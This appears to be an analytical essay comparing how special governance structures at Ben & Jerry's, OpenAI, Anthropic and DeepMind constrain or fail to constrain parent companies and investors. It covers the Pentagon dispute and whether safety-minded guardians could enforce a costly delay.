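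The directors sued Unilever in July 2022, and under the settlement it agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter count this as money extracted from investors, though the directors might reasonably consider it part of their mission. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had breached the settlement.

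In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent board, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. The ousted directors are challenging the changes in court. If they lose, Magnum will have succeeded in removing directors whom the owner was not supposed to be able to remove.

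*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the danger is an unchecked parent company, which can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose and disappoint the investors and customers who supported it. There is good support for this view. The Ben & Jerry's board could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the staff and could transfer the business to Zinger. Similarly, OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023 but no way of keeping the company together afterwards. Both boards could start a conflict that they lacked the power to win. Giving a guardian either more power or less could reduce that risk, so these two cases alone do not favour weaker guardians.

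### Three companies and a kill switch

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI still faces much of the risk it faced in 2023, because its Foundation appoints every director and those directors must ignore profit on safety matters. They don't expect another crisis soon, because the new directors are less likely to provoke one, rivals have caught up, and key engineers could take any abandoned project elsewhere. They worry more about the current directors' successors, who are impossible to predict, as at Ben & Jerry's.

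Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic safer for investors. Its trustees may weigh profit against the mission, and they choose only a majority of the board. Before the stock-market listing, some decisions could also require approval from 61% of the directors or from a director chosen by investors, and the trust's four of seven seats are only 57%. Fried and Reiter give the most weight to the "kill switch", their name for the failsafe that lets a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees. Fried told Gioino that guardians who fear removal will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

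Guardians may offer little protection if investors can remove them. Fried and Reiter accept that this power makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little, but they expect investors to use it only against unreasonable guardians, and not when humanity is really in danger. However, the most valuable precautions may be those whose need is still disputed, and the investors judging whether a precaution is reasonable would also be paying for it.

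The listing has also changed who could remove the trust. Since November, Anthropic's founders have held 50.1% of the vote on general matters, as Stokel-Walker noted, so outside investors very probably cannot remove the trust without them. This weakens the reassurance the paper offered investors in May 2026. The change helps the public only if the founders are more cautious than the investors would have been.

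Fried and Reiter's evidence covers only three companies, two of which had a crisis. They sensibly leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla because they have no outside investors, and Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because their controlling charities depend on the profits and so rarely have reason to sacrifice them. If each company had a 20% chance of a crisis, at least two out of three would have one about 10% of the time, so the record is compatible with a fairly modest risk. Ben & Jerry's also ran for 21 years before its crisis, longer than the 10 or 15 years Fried would want to see Anthropic's arrangement work before expecting anyone to copy it.

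### Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, has nearly the opposite worry. In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published on 19 November 2026, she finds that guardians do too little.

Lévesque compares what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done under their different legal forms. All three began from the idea that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but she concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

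Her explanation is that AI is expensive. A company that must keep raising money to train and run its models has to keep investors interested, whatever its certificate of incorporation commits it to. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

The study ends with ways for outsiders to hold the companies to their missions. Lévesque's announcement of it, *Coming Soon* (2026), highlights shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies, although she expects going public to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. At Anthropic, securities law looks more promising than shareholder activism because the founders can outvote the other shareholders on a shareholder proposal.

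A comparison of three companies cannot isolate the effect of legal form. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. If a special structure makes a company more cautious and a need for money makes it less cautious, the two effects could cancel out, and the companies might behave similarly even though legal form matters. The comparison could also overstate the effect of legal form, because founders who already care about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure. A cautious company with a trust might have been just as cautious without one.

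The public record is also lopsided, because outsiders notice when a company drops a pledge but seldom hear about a product it decided not to build. In an abstract that appeared on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's 2025 structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", a position between Lévesque's and Fried and Reiter's.

### Decisions that cost money

Lévesque's conclusion covers "any tensions", so one clear exception would show it is too broad. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good candidate.

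In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Dario Amodei declined to drop the two limits. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

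Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was worth at most 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was potentially much more expensive, because it could also discourage defence contractors from using Claude. Anthropic may have gained some customers and recruits by refusing, but it knowingly accepted a serious commercial risk and has kept its position through months of litigation. Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it rules out cases like this.

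The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's structure works. Amodei announced it, and there is no public sign that the trustees or the directors they elected had to insist on it. In the same month, under the same structure, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training unilaterally. Within days of the refusal, OpenAI, whose directors are under a stricter rule on safety, announced a Pentagon agreement that it said contained similar limits. In 2018 Google, an ordinary corporation, decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested.

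Anthropic may have lost more business through an earlier decision to hold back Claude. It had trained a first version by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up an AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2022 but had not yet set up its trust.

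| Decision | Legal form at the time | Cost | Who appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google lets Project Maven lapse, 2018 | Ordinary corporation | A military contract, and perhaps later ones | Executives, under pressure from staff |
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | PBC without a trust | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Founders |
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, 2023 | Company under a nonprofit board | Nearly the whole company, until the board reversed itself | Nonprofit directors |
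| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, 2026 | PBC with a trust | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal business | Founders, as far as the public knows |

Only Altman's dismissal clearly depended on a special structure, because investors with ordinary voting rights could have replaced the board. It was also the only one of the four decisions that the company reversed within days. In the other three, the people running the company either wanted to make the sacrifice or gave in to employees who did.

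The public benefit corporation form may have made Anthropic's choices easier. A lawyer quoted by TIME described it as giving a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute fits that description. But an ordinary company's board could very probably have defended the same refusal as good for the company's reputation.

### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

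DeepMind comes closest to showing what happens to a mission-minded laboratory without a special legal form. Google bought the London company in 2014, and its founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

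DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave, because Google's parent, Alphabet, owned the company and paid for its research. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

Google has since drawn the laboratory closer to its business. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to compete with OpenAI. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but they had no legal power to compel it. Google withdrew its weapons pledge the following year, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly supported the decision.

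An independent board might have resisted some of this. But OpenAI also became far more commercial while a nonprofit controlled it, so DeepMind's lack of independence cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind also did a great deal of good under ordinary ownership. It released the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins for free, and biologists all over the world use them. The release cost Google little compared with what it would lose by withholding a leading AI model, so it is better evidence of what a rich owner will permit than of what that owner would do under pressure.

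If DeepMind had won its independence, it would still have needed funding from Google or someone else. If Google had remained its parent company and funder, DeepMind's independent board would have been in much the same position as the board of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever worked around. Google could have cut DeepMind's funding or moved its researchers to another division.

### Would a six-month delay hold?

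If guardians ordered a six-month delay that cost investors $10 billion, the events of 2023 suggest that the outcome could depend on how much employees would lose, as well as on whether the guardians had the legal authority to order it.

If a delay imposed by the guardians reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $10 billion, an employee with $3 million in shares would lose about $20,000. Few people would resign over that, particularly if the chief executive stayed and they believed the risk estimate. At a company worth $40 billion, the same fall in value would lose the employee $750,000, and a competitor might offer to cover the loss. The delay could therefore hold at the larger company and fail at the smaller one, even if the guardians had identical powers at both.

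The guardians would also have to persuade staff that a delay would protect people. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, employees can argue that waiting costs them money without making the public safer. OpenAI's directors lost a similar argument in 2023, when staff could take their work to Microsoft. Guardians who want a delay to last should show employees the evidence and know which executives will carry it out before announcing it.
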